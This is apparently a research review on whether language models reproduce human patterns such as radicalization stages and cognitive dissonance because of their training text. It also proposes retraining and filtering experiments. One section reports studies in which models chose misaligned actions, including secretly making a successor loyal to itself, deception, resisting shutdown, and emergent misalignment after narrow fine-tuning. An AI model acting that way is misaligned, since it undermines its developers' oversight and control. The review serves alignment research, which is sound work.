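The order and labels of the answer options can also change a model's answers. When Schelb and colleagues reversed the answer options of the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard measure of depression, the scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model fell into a different severity category. Lin reports that Oh and Demberg reversed many of their models' preferences in a set of moral dilemmas just by relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

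Instability limits what a test can show. If a test's reliability is the correlation between its scores on two occasions, then

highest possible correlation with anything else = √reliability

so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate with conduct at no more than about 0.63, even if the trait determines the conduct completely. The targets of Seckin and colleagues did well on repeated questions but worse on a reworded one. Nor would perfect stability establish validity. Lin compares it to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same top reading every time.

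### Whose answer it is

Most experiments on extreme views give the model a persona, so a rating partly measures how well the model follows instructions. An actor who filled in a questionnaire as Macbeth would give very violent answers that accurately described Macbeth.

A role affects a model's test scores more when the prompt says more about it. Schelb and colleagues used personas that consisted of a surname with "Ms." or "Mr.", and most questionnaire scores barely differed between personas. By contrast, Lin cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which prompts that explicitly assigned GPT-3.5 a personality could shift its personality scores, which otherwise stayed stable for about four months.

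A single line of text can make a model appear to have a trait. Mahzarin Banaji, a Harvard psychologist known for work on implicit bias, and two colleagues asked GPT, Gemini and Claude to pair pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of AI models and companies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* reports that all three preferred their own names. The preference disappeared when the researchers used a programming interface, which left out a line telling the model what it was, and returned when they put the line back. When they told a model that it was a different one, it preferred that model's name.

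This is hard to reconcile with interpreting the result as self-love in the network, since the network's weights were the same throughout. It is consistent with self-love in a character that the context specifies. Radicalization scores could also depend on the character, and an experiment that tests only one persona per conversation would not reveal this.

According to Lin, the problem is hard to avoid because a model given too little detail may answer a different question from the one the researcher intended, while a prompt with too much detail mainly shows that the model can follow it.

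### How the model arrives at its answer

A person considering a violent protest may think of the police, their own anger and the friends who would be there, whereas a model computes which answer is likely to follow the text before it. Lin uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for this situation, in which the answer comes from a different process than the one the interpretation assumes. For example, because people often write that they feel anxious in company, a model can produce the same answer without any process resembling anxiety.

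Sühr and colleagues found models that agreed they were extroverts and also agreed they were introverts. A person who did this would seem careless or confused, but the simplest explanation for a model is a habit of agreeing, which post-training may have strengthened. The same habit would raise a model's score on any radicalization scale where "yes" is always the extreme answer.

But knowing that a model predicts text does not settle what happens inside it. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to critics who dismiss models as "just" next-token predictors without saying which capacity they lack. Models are trained to predict text, and a network could do part of that by developing something that works like an intention. Deciding whether it has done so requires evidence about its internal states, which neither a questionnaire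 nor a general description of how models produce text can supply.

### Recognising an experiment and matching its results

If models resemble people because they recognise the experiments, they should resemble people most in the ones they recognise. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could test this on a large scale because it converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models. The experiments concern everyday reasoning, such as judging who deserves blame for an accident or working out what a speaker meant.

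They then showed models the materials of 175 experiments and asked for the title of the source paper, without internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 correctly, or 17%. Gemini 3 Flash named 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 named five. None of the three models showed a significant correlation between how close its title was to the right one and how close its answers were to the human answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation was 0.108, which would account for about 1% of the variation.

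This is useful evidence against attributing every humanlike result to contamination, but it has limits. With this number of experiments, the data are still compatible with a true correlation of roughly 0.25. A model might also remember a finding, such as how people assign blame, without remembering the paper's title or who published it. Since even the best model failed to name most of the papers, the result applies mainly to experiments that are not famous.

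The models also matched people less closely than one might expect if they were reciting results. In text experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in average human answers, compared with 93% when Wu and colleagues used one half of the human participants to predict the other. To check whether poor human data explained the gap, they reran 15 experiments with 521 new people. The new human averages accounted for 84% of the variation in the old ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers accounted for 62%. The gap counts equally against the idea that models simply reproduce published findings and the idea that they share the psychology behind those findings.

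### Essays about Putin

The dispute over cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o shows how hard it is to interpret a striking match between a model's behavior and people's. In Leon Festinger's 1957 theory, dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict, and they can relieve it by changing the belief. Psychologists often study it by asking people to write an essay against their own opinion. Many then move toward the essay's position, especially if they believe they chose to write it. A similar process could contribute to radicalization, since someone who has defended violence for a cause might come to believe more strongly in what they defended. Dissonance is therefore a good candidate for a process that people and models share.

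In the first study of *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a favourable essay about Vladimir Putin in 50 runs, a hostile one in another 50, and a control essay on the normal distribution, a topic in statistics, in a further 50. They then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should base its answers on its broad knowledge, not on the essay. The model rated Putin on four seven-point questions, each in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could influence another. Because ChatGPT's answers varied between days and accounts, the researchers ran all three conditions on the same account and the same day.

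The essays had a large effect. Ratings were 2.16 standard deviations higher than in the control after a favourable essay and 1.80 lower after a hostile one. Lehr and colleagues recognized that this might have nothing to do with dissonance, since a model that has just written praise is likely to continue in the same tone. They reasoned that if context caused the effect, it should be the same whether or not the model had chosen which essay to write.

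Their second study tested this with 900 runs, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model it could "freely choose" which essay to write, but added that they already had more of one kind and that the other would help them more. This is a standard instruction in dissonance research. In the other half, they ordered the essay they wanted. The table gives the shift from the matching control condition, in standard deviations of all the ratings in the study.

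| | Ordered to write the essay | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| After a favourable essay | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| After a hostile essay | −0.81 | −1.09 |
| Gap between the two | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Choice widened the gap by about a third, and the difference was statistically significant for both kinds of essay. Lehr and colleagues tested whether this was because the model wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice. They had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity, and controlling for these ratings hardly reduced the effect. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, replications with essays on Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi confirmed the result.

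Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has "kernels" of a humanlike self, meaning something that functions like one. They added that this was most likely a kind of mimicry and did not imply consciousness.

About three quarters of the gap also appeared when the model had no choice about what to write. People's attitudes usually change little when they write under orders, and Lehr and colleagues accept that effects of context may explain this part. The argument for dissonance therefore depends entirely on the remaining quarter.

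The effect sizes also need careful interpretation. The gap was 4.18 times the standard deviation within each condition with choice and 3.23 times without, far more than in studies of people. But repeated runs of one model tend to vary much less than a group of people does, as Wu and colleagues noticed in their own data, and this smaller variation makes the standardized gap larger. The model rated Putin's leadership about 1.5 points higher after choosing the favourable essay than after choosing the hostile one, which is a big change for a 600-word essay but less astonishing than the standardized figures suggest. The 900 runs reliably show how one model responded to one set of prompts, but they are not equivalent to 900 participants.

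### The critics and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study in the chat interface, through the programming interface, and with the whole exchange pasted into a single message. In each setting, the model wrote the essay in some runs, and the user's message supplied it in others. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in every condition, even when the model had not written it. Cummins and colleagues concluded that the model was responding to the general context, and that neither dissonance nor anything like a self was needed to explain the results.

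They also objected to treating the context as a rival explanation, because everything a model writes depends on its context, so the effect of choice must also be an effect of context. This is correct, but it doesn't show what process in the model produced the effect. Similarly, everything a person does depends on the brain, and psychologists still want to know whether the brain produced a given act by dissonance or by something else.

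The experiment is good evidence that an essay can shift a model's answers even if the model did not write it. People can also change their minds after reading someone else's argument, and this does not count as dissonance. But Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, so they did not compare essays written by choice with essays written on orders. Their results explain the part of the shift that Lehr and colleagues had already partly conceded, but not the additional effect of choice.

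Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, rejected the charge that they had read human qualities into the model, since they had described the effect as mimicry from the start. They also presented new data which, in their view, invalidate the critics' evidence. The dispute is partly about wording, because the preprint of the original study used the term cognitive consistency, which describes a pattern in the answers, while the published title uses cognitive dissonance, which many readers will take to mean a feeling.

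Neither experiment rules out a simpler explanation for the effect of choice. A free choice reveals more about a writer than obedience does, so a text predictor should treat the two cases differently, although Banaji told the Harvard Gazette that a machine should not care whether it acted freely or under instruction. Suppose a reader thinks it 20% likely that the writer of an essay approves of Putin. Given a choice, a writer who approves might produce the favourable essay 90% of the time, and one who disapproves but wants to help might do so 60% of the time. A favourable essay then raises the probability of approval from 20% to about 27%. If they were ordered to write it, both would do so every time, and the probability would stay at 20%.

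A model that infers its character from the conversation would therefore give Putin higher ratings after a choice than after an order. It could do this without feeling discomfort and without training text that describes dissonance research. The inference resembles the one in the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behavior. The two prompts also differed in wording and in the reason they gave for the request, and either difference could have contributed.

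### "But that's in its training data"

Banaji often hears this response when she presents findings about bias in models. She considers it a poor excuse for tolerating the bias and also disputes it as an explanation. She cites another study, in which researchers asked OpenAI's image generator 100 times for a realistic picture of a human. Nearly every picture showed a white man in his thirties with dark hair, and other words for "human" gave the same result. Banaji argues that the training data must connect the word with people of all kinds, so the bias must arise later, when the system generates the image.

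The example shows that a model's output can be far narrower than its training data, but not that the data played no part. If 20% of the pictures labelled "human" showed such men and no other type exceeded 5%, a system that favoured the most common type would produce such men almost every time. The type would still come from the data, although a later step removed the variety.

For radicalization, this means that how often a pattern appears in the training text is a poor guide to how often it appears in the output. A model could regularly produce extremist speech in the right context even if such speech is rare in its training text. But the example concerns pictures and social bias, so it does not directly support the claim that GPT-4o's dissonance came from something other than text about dissonance.

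### Why a famous finding is a poor test

Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that dissonance, unlike bias against groups, is not known to be embedded in language. Bias can enter a model through word patterns that no one intended, for example when writers mention one group more often in connection with crime. No such pattern is known for dissonance, but the training text almost certainly describes it explicitly. According to the same article, the classic demonstrations are standard material in introductory psychology courses, and Lehr and colleagues followed the usual procedure, including the remark that one kind of essay would be more useful.

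GPT-4o could have produced the expected result in several ways. It might have recognised the experiment and behaved like the participants described in textbooks. It might have learned from ordinary writing that people defend what they have chosen to do, or have inferred the speaker's opinion from the choice. It might also share some process with people. All of these predict a larger shift after a choice, so observing that shift does little to show which explanation is right. Checking whether the model can name the experiment would not settle the question either, because recognising a paper had little to do with the results in CogGym.

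Moghaddam's staircase is also widely described, so it raises the same difficulty. A better test would use an effect that psychologists had found in people but not yet published, or one for which the textbooks predict the wrong result. A model's failure to show a well-known effect would be further evidence that descriptions in the training text are not enough to produce it.

### Attitude change written as instructions

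In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 2 to play participants in three classic experiments. In one, people rate items before and after choosing between them. In another, they finish a dull task and then agree to tell the next participant that it was fun. In the third, they face the prospect of eating a worm. When given only a persona, memories and a description of the scene, with no further instructions on how to think, the characters did not change their attitudes in any of the experiments, even though accounts of at least the dull task were very probably in Gemma's training text.

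The effects appeared once the researchers wrote a theory into the procedure. For Festinger's theory, the model summarised the character's situation, listed three attitudes and three beliefs, then looked for a conflict among them. If it found an important one, the program recorded that the character felt discomfort. The model then proposed three ways to resolve the conflict, by changing a belief, an attitude or a plan, and added the most plausible one to the character's memory. A second version, based on the psychologist Elliot Aronson's work, responded only to conflicts that threatened the character's view of itself as moral or competent. A third followed Bem and used three questions about the character's own behaviour, without searching for conflict.

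All three versions reproduced the classic results and the finding that people change their attitudes less after affirming a value that matters to them. But the researchers had to adjust the scenes by hand until the effects were stable. In early runs, for instance, every character waited in a café before the experiment, which caused unintended dissonance in characters who would not have wanted to be there. Matyas and colleagues regard the adjustment as part of the method, because it reveals conditions the original theories left unstated. The adjustment also means that the final match with the classic results is not independent evidence for any of the theories.

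The plain version's failure does not contradict the results for GPT-4o, because the two studies used different models and experiments, and GPT-4o had a whole essay about Putin in its context when it answered. Together, the studies suggest that a model does not always show a human effect described in its training text, and that whether it does depends heavily on the set-up.

*Confident but Conflicted* (Lerman, 2026) uses "dissonance" in a different sense, to mean the conflict between what a model has said and new evidence against it. Across 12 health claims, four models differed considerably in how easily such evidence persuaded them, and none gave way on clearly false claims. The study tested persuasion and involved no essay or choice, so it is not a second demonstration of the effect in GPT-4o.

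Perhaps the most useful result for research on radicalization is that three rival theories produced the same behaviour in the same model. If someone wrote Borum's four statements into a similar procedure, one step at a time, the character would very likely move from grievance to hatred in the right order. A procedure based on need, narrative and network would probably produce a similar transcript. Readers could not tell from the transcripts which theory was in the instructions, let alone what an uninstructed model does when it becomes more extreme.

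## Tests that change the training data

The most direct test of the contamination explanation is to retrain a model without any descriptions of people radicalizing, give it the same post-training and conversations as a model trained on the full corpus, and see whether it still reproduces the pattern. If it did, that would be evidence that the descriptions are not the only cause, provided the researchers had removed all of them.

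Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes a model's training data to test this for radicalization. The closest work is on AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down.

### Training models without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models misbehave partly because they have learned from science fiction, news and research papers how AIs misbehave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model learned from about 500 billion tokens of web text and then from about 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The models differed in what this text contained about AI:

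- The unfiltered model learned from the ordinary corpus.
- The filtered model learned from a corpus without documents that used terms such as "large language models" or "Skynet", or that mentioned a robot or similar entity together with a word such as "kills" or "deceives". The filter caught 9.3% of the web text, and the researchers filled the gap with other documents from the same corpus.
- The misalignment model learned from the ordinary corpus plus invented documents about AIs that behave badly, which made up about 1% of its tokens.
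- The alignment model learned from the ordinary corpus plus a similar amount of invented text about AIs that behave well.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one good and one bad. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question for each of the two models. The researchers held out the other 1,503 questions, which no invented document covered, to test whether a model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

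All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. For the results after post-training, the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | Before post-training: main questions | Before: held-out questions | After post-training: main questions | After: held-out questions |
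|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misalignment | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Alignment | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Before post-training, the filtered model chose the bad action 31% of the time on the main questions, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate to 9% on the main questions and 6% on the held-out questions. Documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate to 51% on the main questions but made no difference on the held-out ones.

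After post-training, the misalignment model chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to remove. When the researchers instead saved such documents until the 50-billion-token stage or a final billion tokens of extra training, the rate rose to 67% and 74% on the main questions, and to 60% and 68% on the held-out questions. Post-training brought the main rate in these versions down only to about 42%, still above the unfiltered model's 34%.

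### What the choices prove

The experiment shows that descriptions can cause behaviour, because the researchers chose which text each model learned from. The good examples also affected answers to held-out questions, so the models did more than memorise answers. The experiment provides stronger evidence than any study that searches a finished model's corpus for matching documents.

The filtering experiment does not show how much misbehaviour would remain if all the descriptions of it were gone. The test offers two options, so a model with no idea how an AI should behave would choose the bad one 50% of the time by guessing. The filtered model chose it 31% of the time, and some of those choices may have been guesses. Others may reflect text about scheming and power-hungry humans, which stayed in the corpus, or documents about AI that the filter missed.

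The comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models is also less clean than the table suggests. The unfiltered model's pretraining came from an earlier project, and of the four it had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position. Each question appeared in both orders, so this tendency pulls the rate toward 50%. For most prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. At 60%, position would decide a fifth of the answers, which would turn a rate of 31% into about 35%:

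0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31% ≈ 35%

That is well below 45%, so the filter probably reduced bad choices. But the researchers could afford only one training run per condition, so it is unclear how much two runs on the same text would have differed.

The form of the descriptions also mattered. Most of the invented documents were dense accounts of what an AI did in a dangerous situation and why it rejected the alternative. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and it improved the models' choices far less. They suggest this may be because much of a story's text is plot and scenery, and because these stories were set in ordinary situations, unlike the dangerous ones in the questions. If the same holds for radicalization, a page of theory could influence a model more than a page of memoir, although there may be enough memoirs and novels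 to make up the difference.

A further test bears more directly on whether descriptions in the training text are the only cause. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, the kind of narrow training that produces emergent misalignment. All four became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining text gave consistent protection. After the medical training, the filtered model answered a question about men and women by recommending strictly enforced gender roles and male control of most decisions. A model can therefore acquire a broadly bad character even if it has seen very little text about bad AIs. However, the filtered model had learned from plenty of text by and about bigots and tyrants, and may have imitated them.

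### Writing a character into pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added a character's own words to the training text instead of descriptions of its conduct. They wrote a list of values for the assistant, called a constitution, and had another model write first-person comments on about 51 million web documents as a character with those values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and followed a marker that identified the assistant as the speaker. The annotated text was half harmful and half harmless.

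The main models had 3 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens. Some trained on the comments from the start, others only near the end of pretraining, and others at both times. Two comparison models trained without the comments, and one of these also did not learn from the harmful documents. To keep everything else the same, Minder and colleagues left those documents in its training data and switched off learning while it processed them.

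Models trained with the comments from the start followed the constitution more closely and chose fewer harmful actions in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the other models, including the one trained without the harmful documents, favoured learning and creativity. Adding the comments late in training made a model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers but did not change its values. The advantage of early over late comments in the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one.

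Tice and colleagues found that documents added late had the largest effects on base models. The two studies seem to disagree about timing, but they measured different things. After post-training, the alignment model that had documents throughout training did slightly better than the one that had them only at the end. An experiment on radicalization should exclude descriptions of it from every stage of training, because removing them only from the later stages could leave early effects in place.

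Post-training also has to connect the assistant to the character. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits shrank when the example conversations in post-training did not match the character in the comments. An assistant might therefore show no sign of a pattern that the same network readily produces in another persona. Researchers who removed the descriptions and tested only the default assistant could conclude that the descriptions had no effect when post-training had only hidden it.

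Later training can also erase what a model learned from documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked good AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of such compassion, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. However, the alignment model of Tice and colleagues kept its low rate of bad choices after further training on 1.9 million conversations of quiz questions and programming, perhaps because it had learned from far more documents, spread throughout pretraining.

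### The same experiment for radicalization

A version for radicalization would need to separate theories, narrated cases and extremist speech, because the five explanations differ in which of these they depend on. Eight models would be enough for a first attempt:

- one trained on the full corpus;
- three trained without theories, without narrated cases or without extremist speech;
- one trained without any of the three;
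- one trained without an equal amount of other political and historical text, to check whether losing that much text matters in itself;
- one trained without any of the three but with added documents that describe a false order of stages;
- one trained like the previous model, except that the added documents mention the same stages in no particular order.

The false documents might state that radicalization begins when people accept violence, after which they choose an enemy and finally discover a grievance. They could also include a detail unrelated to extremism, such as taking up beekeeping just before choosing an enemy. If a model that was growing more extreme mentioned beekeeping at that point, researchers would know that the detail came from the false documents.

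The documents without an order serve as a control, because any extra training can change a model. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) used a similar control. Before any extra training, a small model found the option that was good for everyone in 22 of 40 scenarios. It found 33 after training on documents about the shared welfare of humans, nature and AI, but only 17 after training on an equal amount of similar writing without that content, so the improvement came from the content.

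To measure the order, coders who did not know which model they were reading would mark where each of Borum's four statements first appeared in a transcript. Four statements make six pairs, which gives a simple score:

order score = (pairs in Borum's order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ 6

A transcript that follows Borum's order scores 1, one in the opposite order scores −1, and random orders average 0. If only "it's not fair" and "it's your fault" trade places, the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. The simulated user would have to stay equally angry throughout, so that the model could not copy the order from the user. The researchers would score extremity separately.

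The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Removal that weakens the pattern most | All three removed | False order added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the theory | Theories | The order disappears | The model follows the false order |
| Imitation of narrated cases | Narrated cases | The order and much of the escalation disappear | The model follows it if the documents tell it as stories |
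| Character inferred from text | Extremist speech | A vaguer extremist, whose traits appear together | No effect on the order |
| General effects of conversation | None | Views still become more extreme | No effect on the order |
| Processes shared with humans | None | The pattern survives | No effect on the order |

Changing the training text can show whether models still reproduce the pattern without descriptions of it. It cannot show whether general effects of conversation or shared processes better explain the pattern, because the two explanations predict almost the same results.

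Removing descriptions of radicalization from the training data could also make a finished assistant worse. A model that has learned how people radicalize may recognize the process in a conversation and respond cautiously, as GPT-5.2 and Claude did when they recognized Lee's delusions. Tice and colleagues' misalignment model ended up better behaved than their unfiltered one, which supports this possibility. The researchers should therefore test each model before and after post-training, both in human personas and in its default character.

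If a model followed the false order, this would prove that descriptions can determine the order of its statements, but not that Borum's bulletin or similar texts had done so in existing models. The evidence about existing models would be even weaker if the researchers had to add a great deal of text. In the experiments on AI misbehaviour, invented documents made up 1% of the tokens, about twenty times the share of documents in Dolma that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate to be extremist. A convincing test would add about as much text describing the false order as the training data already contains about the real theories.

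### What it would cost

Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s to train each model, which would cost about $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. Training eight such models would cost about $280,000, or about $840,000 if each were trained three times to measure random variation. Documents added in the last billion tokens of training had strong effects, so researchers could save money by starting from the finished model trained without the descriptions and training it further on the false order. An academic group would need a grant to run these tests, but the cost would be small for a large AI developer.

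Smaller models cost less to train but may not show the pattern at all. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters for about 2,000 hours each on older A100 chips. These models scored about 23% on a broad four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, where guessing gives 25%. They would be unlikely to manage the 30-turn political conversations that Seckin and colleagues ran with an 8-billion-parameter model. Whatever the size, researchers should first train a model on the full corpus and continue only if it becomes more extreme in conversation.

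Another way to save money is to repeat only part of the training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) start from a saved intermediate version of a model, edit the relevant documents in the next batch of text and train on that batch again. To study how a model learns that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they would edit documents that mention both. Any difference from the original model must come from the edits. But the intermediate version has already learned from all the earlier batches, so a pattern that survived the edits could still come from descriptions in those batches. Nadkarni and colleagues also found that the usual ways of choosing relevant documents do not fully account for a model's knowledge or biases, so edits can miss relevant text.

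### What a filter leaves behind

No filter would find every extremist document. If Dolma contains 2.5 million of them, a filter that caught 99% would leave 25,000. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 5 billion documents, it would discard 50 million harmless ones, or about twenty for each extremist document it removed.

Those losses could produce a misleading result. A model trained without words such as "martyr", "oppressor" or "uprising" would have trouble stating an extreme political view, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it failed to do so because it had no descriptions of radicalization to imitate. Missing knowledge may also have distorted the results when Tice and colleagues gave their filtered model a personality test. It scored higher than the unfiltered model on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. They attributed this to a poor understanding of how an AI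 should behave, since its answers were closer to random. Their word list was also broad enough to remove a podcast in which a guest imagined humans at war with another intelligent species.

Filters for harmful text in general miss some harmful passages and flag others that are worth keeping. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that they overlooked an advertisement for cannabis sweets, while one annotator warned that removing another sentence would mean a "loss of some political points of view". A filter for radicalization would be most likely to wrongly remove angry but peaceful political writing. Researchers would therefore have to check that every model could still explain a political grievance and recognise an angry speaker before comparing how extreme the models became.

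Even a filter that removed every description of radicalization would leave the same sequence of events in family sagas, scripture and histories of almost any revolt. If researchers removed these texts too, they would no longer be testing the effect of descriptions of radicalization, and the training data would lack much of human history and literature.

Linguists have faced this problem with grammar. *Under the Influence* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed a construction from the training text and tested whether models could still handle it. It reports that Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" and found that models could still handle them because related constructions remained. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applied the method to a wide range of constructions and concluded that memorising the training text cannot be the only reason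 models succeed. Oba and colleagues instead inserted invented words into the training text. Their models learned how to use a word from direct examples but not from indirect evidence.

If a model still showed a radicalization pattern after its training data was filtered, the pattern might come from documents the filter missed, from related stories, or from a process that needs neither. Researchers could narrow this down by training several models with progressively wider filters, the first removing text about political extremism, the next also removing text about feuds and revenge, and so on. A pattern that faded steadily as the filters widened would probably depend on stories of this kind, while one that stayed equally strong would be good evidence of an independent mechanism.

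### Models that stop before the theories

The best-known stage theories of radicalization appeared between 2003 and 2007, so a language model trained only on older text could not have learned Borum's order from any of them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such models, including Ranke-4B, a family whose training text ends at dates between 1913 and 1946.

The chat models with the most suitable training dates come from *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025). There is one for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text available by then. The 2002 model would have learned about the attacks of 11 September 2001 but not about the stage models of radicalization that followed, so researchers could compare it with the 2008 model. However, these chat models are weak. The 1999 version won about 13% of comparisons with a small chat model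 from Alibaba. Some of the conversations used in post-training also came from GPT-3, which was trained on much later text. He, Lv and colleagues removed conversations that mentioned later events or ideas, but this filter cannot remove every pattern the chat models might pick up from GPT-3's text.

Larger models exist for earlier periods. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model released in April and trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Its developers also trained a model with the same design and the same amount of computing on modern web text, which makes Talkie the obvious candidate for a comparison. However, some later text got into Talkie's training data, and it can give facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its developers also used current Claude models in its post-training.

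*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has cleaner post-training. The example answers used to train it come from documents written before 1913 and, apart from common function words, use only words from those documents. But one version was trained to chat on about 1,000 examples, at most 30 of which had more than one exchange, so it would probably handle a long argument poorly.

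A difference between an old model and a modern one would also be hard to interpret. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people interact with either Talkie or GPT-5.5. They warn that no available model differs from a historical one only in the date at which its training text ends. Even Talkie and its twin differ in other ways, because Talkie learned from scanned pages whose transcriptions are full of errors. In a test by Levine and colleagues, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones, and 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. A test of radicalization also needs long conversations, but Talkie is less able to stay coherent in them, which is partly why Yakura and colleagues used short, structured tasks.

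Old text also describes radicals. By 1930, newspapers had covered decades of anarchist bombings and assassinations, and Joseph Conrad had published *The Secret Agent*, a novel about a bomb plot in London. Experiments with Talkie could therefore test whether a model is recalling the stage theories, but not whether it is imitating accounts of real or fictional radicals. This would be a modest gain, because recalling the theories explains little of what the experiments on extreme views have found.

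Talkie may be more useful for the dispute over cognitive dissonance. Festinger published the theory in 1957, so Talkie's training text, which dates from before 1931, should contain no descriptions of the essay experiments that Lehr and colleagues imitated with GPT-4o. Researchers could have Talkie write for or against a politician of the 1920s, with or without a choice, and then ask for its opinion of him. If having a choice clearly changed that opinion, descriptions of dissonance research could not be the reason. The model might still have inferred the writer's opinion from the choice, which requires no knowledge of that research.

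## Tests on finished models

Most researchers cannot retrain a large model, but they can experiment on a finished one. They can vary the conversation and record the model's answers, and if its weights are public, they can also read and change its activations.

The table lists the results researchers would expect from seven such tests under each of the five explanations. A "shift" is movement toward more extreme statements or choices. The entries are inferences from the explanations, not findings, and nobody appears to have run all seven tests on models that were becoming more extreme.

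| Test | Recall of the theory | Imitation of narrated cases | Character inferred from text | General effects of conversation | Processes shared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar setting, no political words | No stages | Smaller shift, unless the plot is familiar | Smaller shift, unless the setting suggests a fanatic | Same shift | Same shift |
| Little-known moderating factor | No effect | Little effect | Some effect, if ordinary writing implies it | No effect | Same effect as in people |
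| Default assistant instead of a human role | Stages possible in both | Shift mainly in the human role | Shift mainly in the human role | Shift in both | Shift in both |
| Costly choices instead of ratings | Words change, choices do not | Choices follow the usual story | Choices fit the character | Choices please the user | Choices change with stated views |
| Context cleared, except for the model's last statement | Stages do not resume | Story resumes if the statement suggests it | Character returns if the statement suggests it | Part of the shift remains | Shift remains |
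| Counterarguments | Model gives way | Model resists if converts in stories do | Model resists while the character lasts | Model gives way to the new speaker | Model resists, more so after a commitment |
| Suppressing the internal representation of a convert | Stages weaken | Shift stops | Shift weakens | Shift continues | Either result |

Entries in the same row often agree, so one test can rule out one or two explanations at most.

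### The same pressure in an unfamiliar setting

A model given a published test word for word may simply reproduce text from its training data. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) therefore advises researchers to keep the structure of a human experiment but change its wording, characters, actions and order.

A test for radicalization could be set on an invented coast where two crews record the tides and disagree about whether to ring a bell before or after each reading. The model plays a member of the crew that has lost its standing after an insult. A partner praises the model, dwells on the insult and criticises the other crew. The extreme responses would be to withhold readings or spoil the other crew's logbooks. The text would mention no nation, faith, party or oppression.

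The researchers would also need a neutral conversation about the tides, and a political version with and without the same pressure. If pressure raised the model's willingness to sabotage opponents by 1.2 points in the political setting and 1.1 in the coastal one, accounts of political extremists could explain little of the rise, unless the model had treated the crews as feuding clans. The researchers could check for this by asking a separate copy of the model what the story resembles.

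In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues collected 39 moral principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice* and had language models write new dilemmas based on them, so that the tested models could not have memorised the questions. The tested models' stated beliefs still shifted a great deal. But the principles came from a published book, so the models may already have known the arguments.

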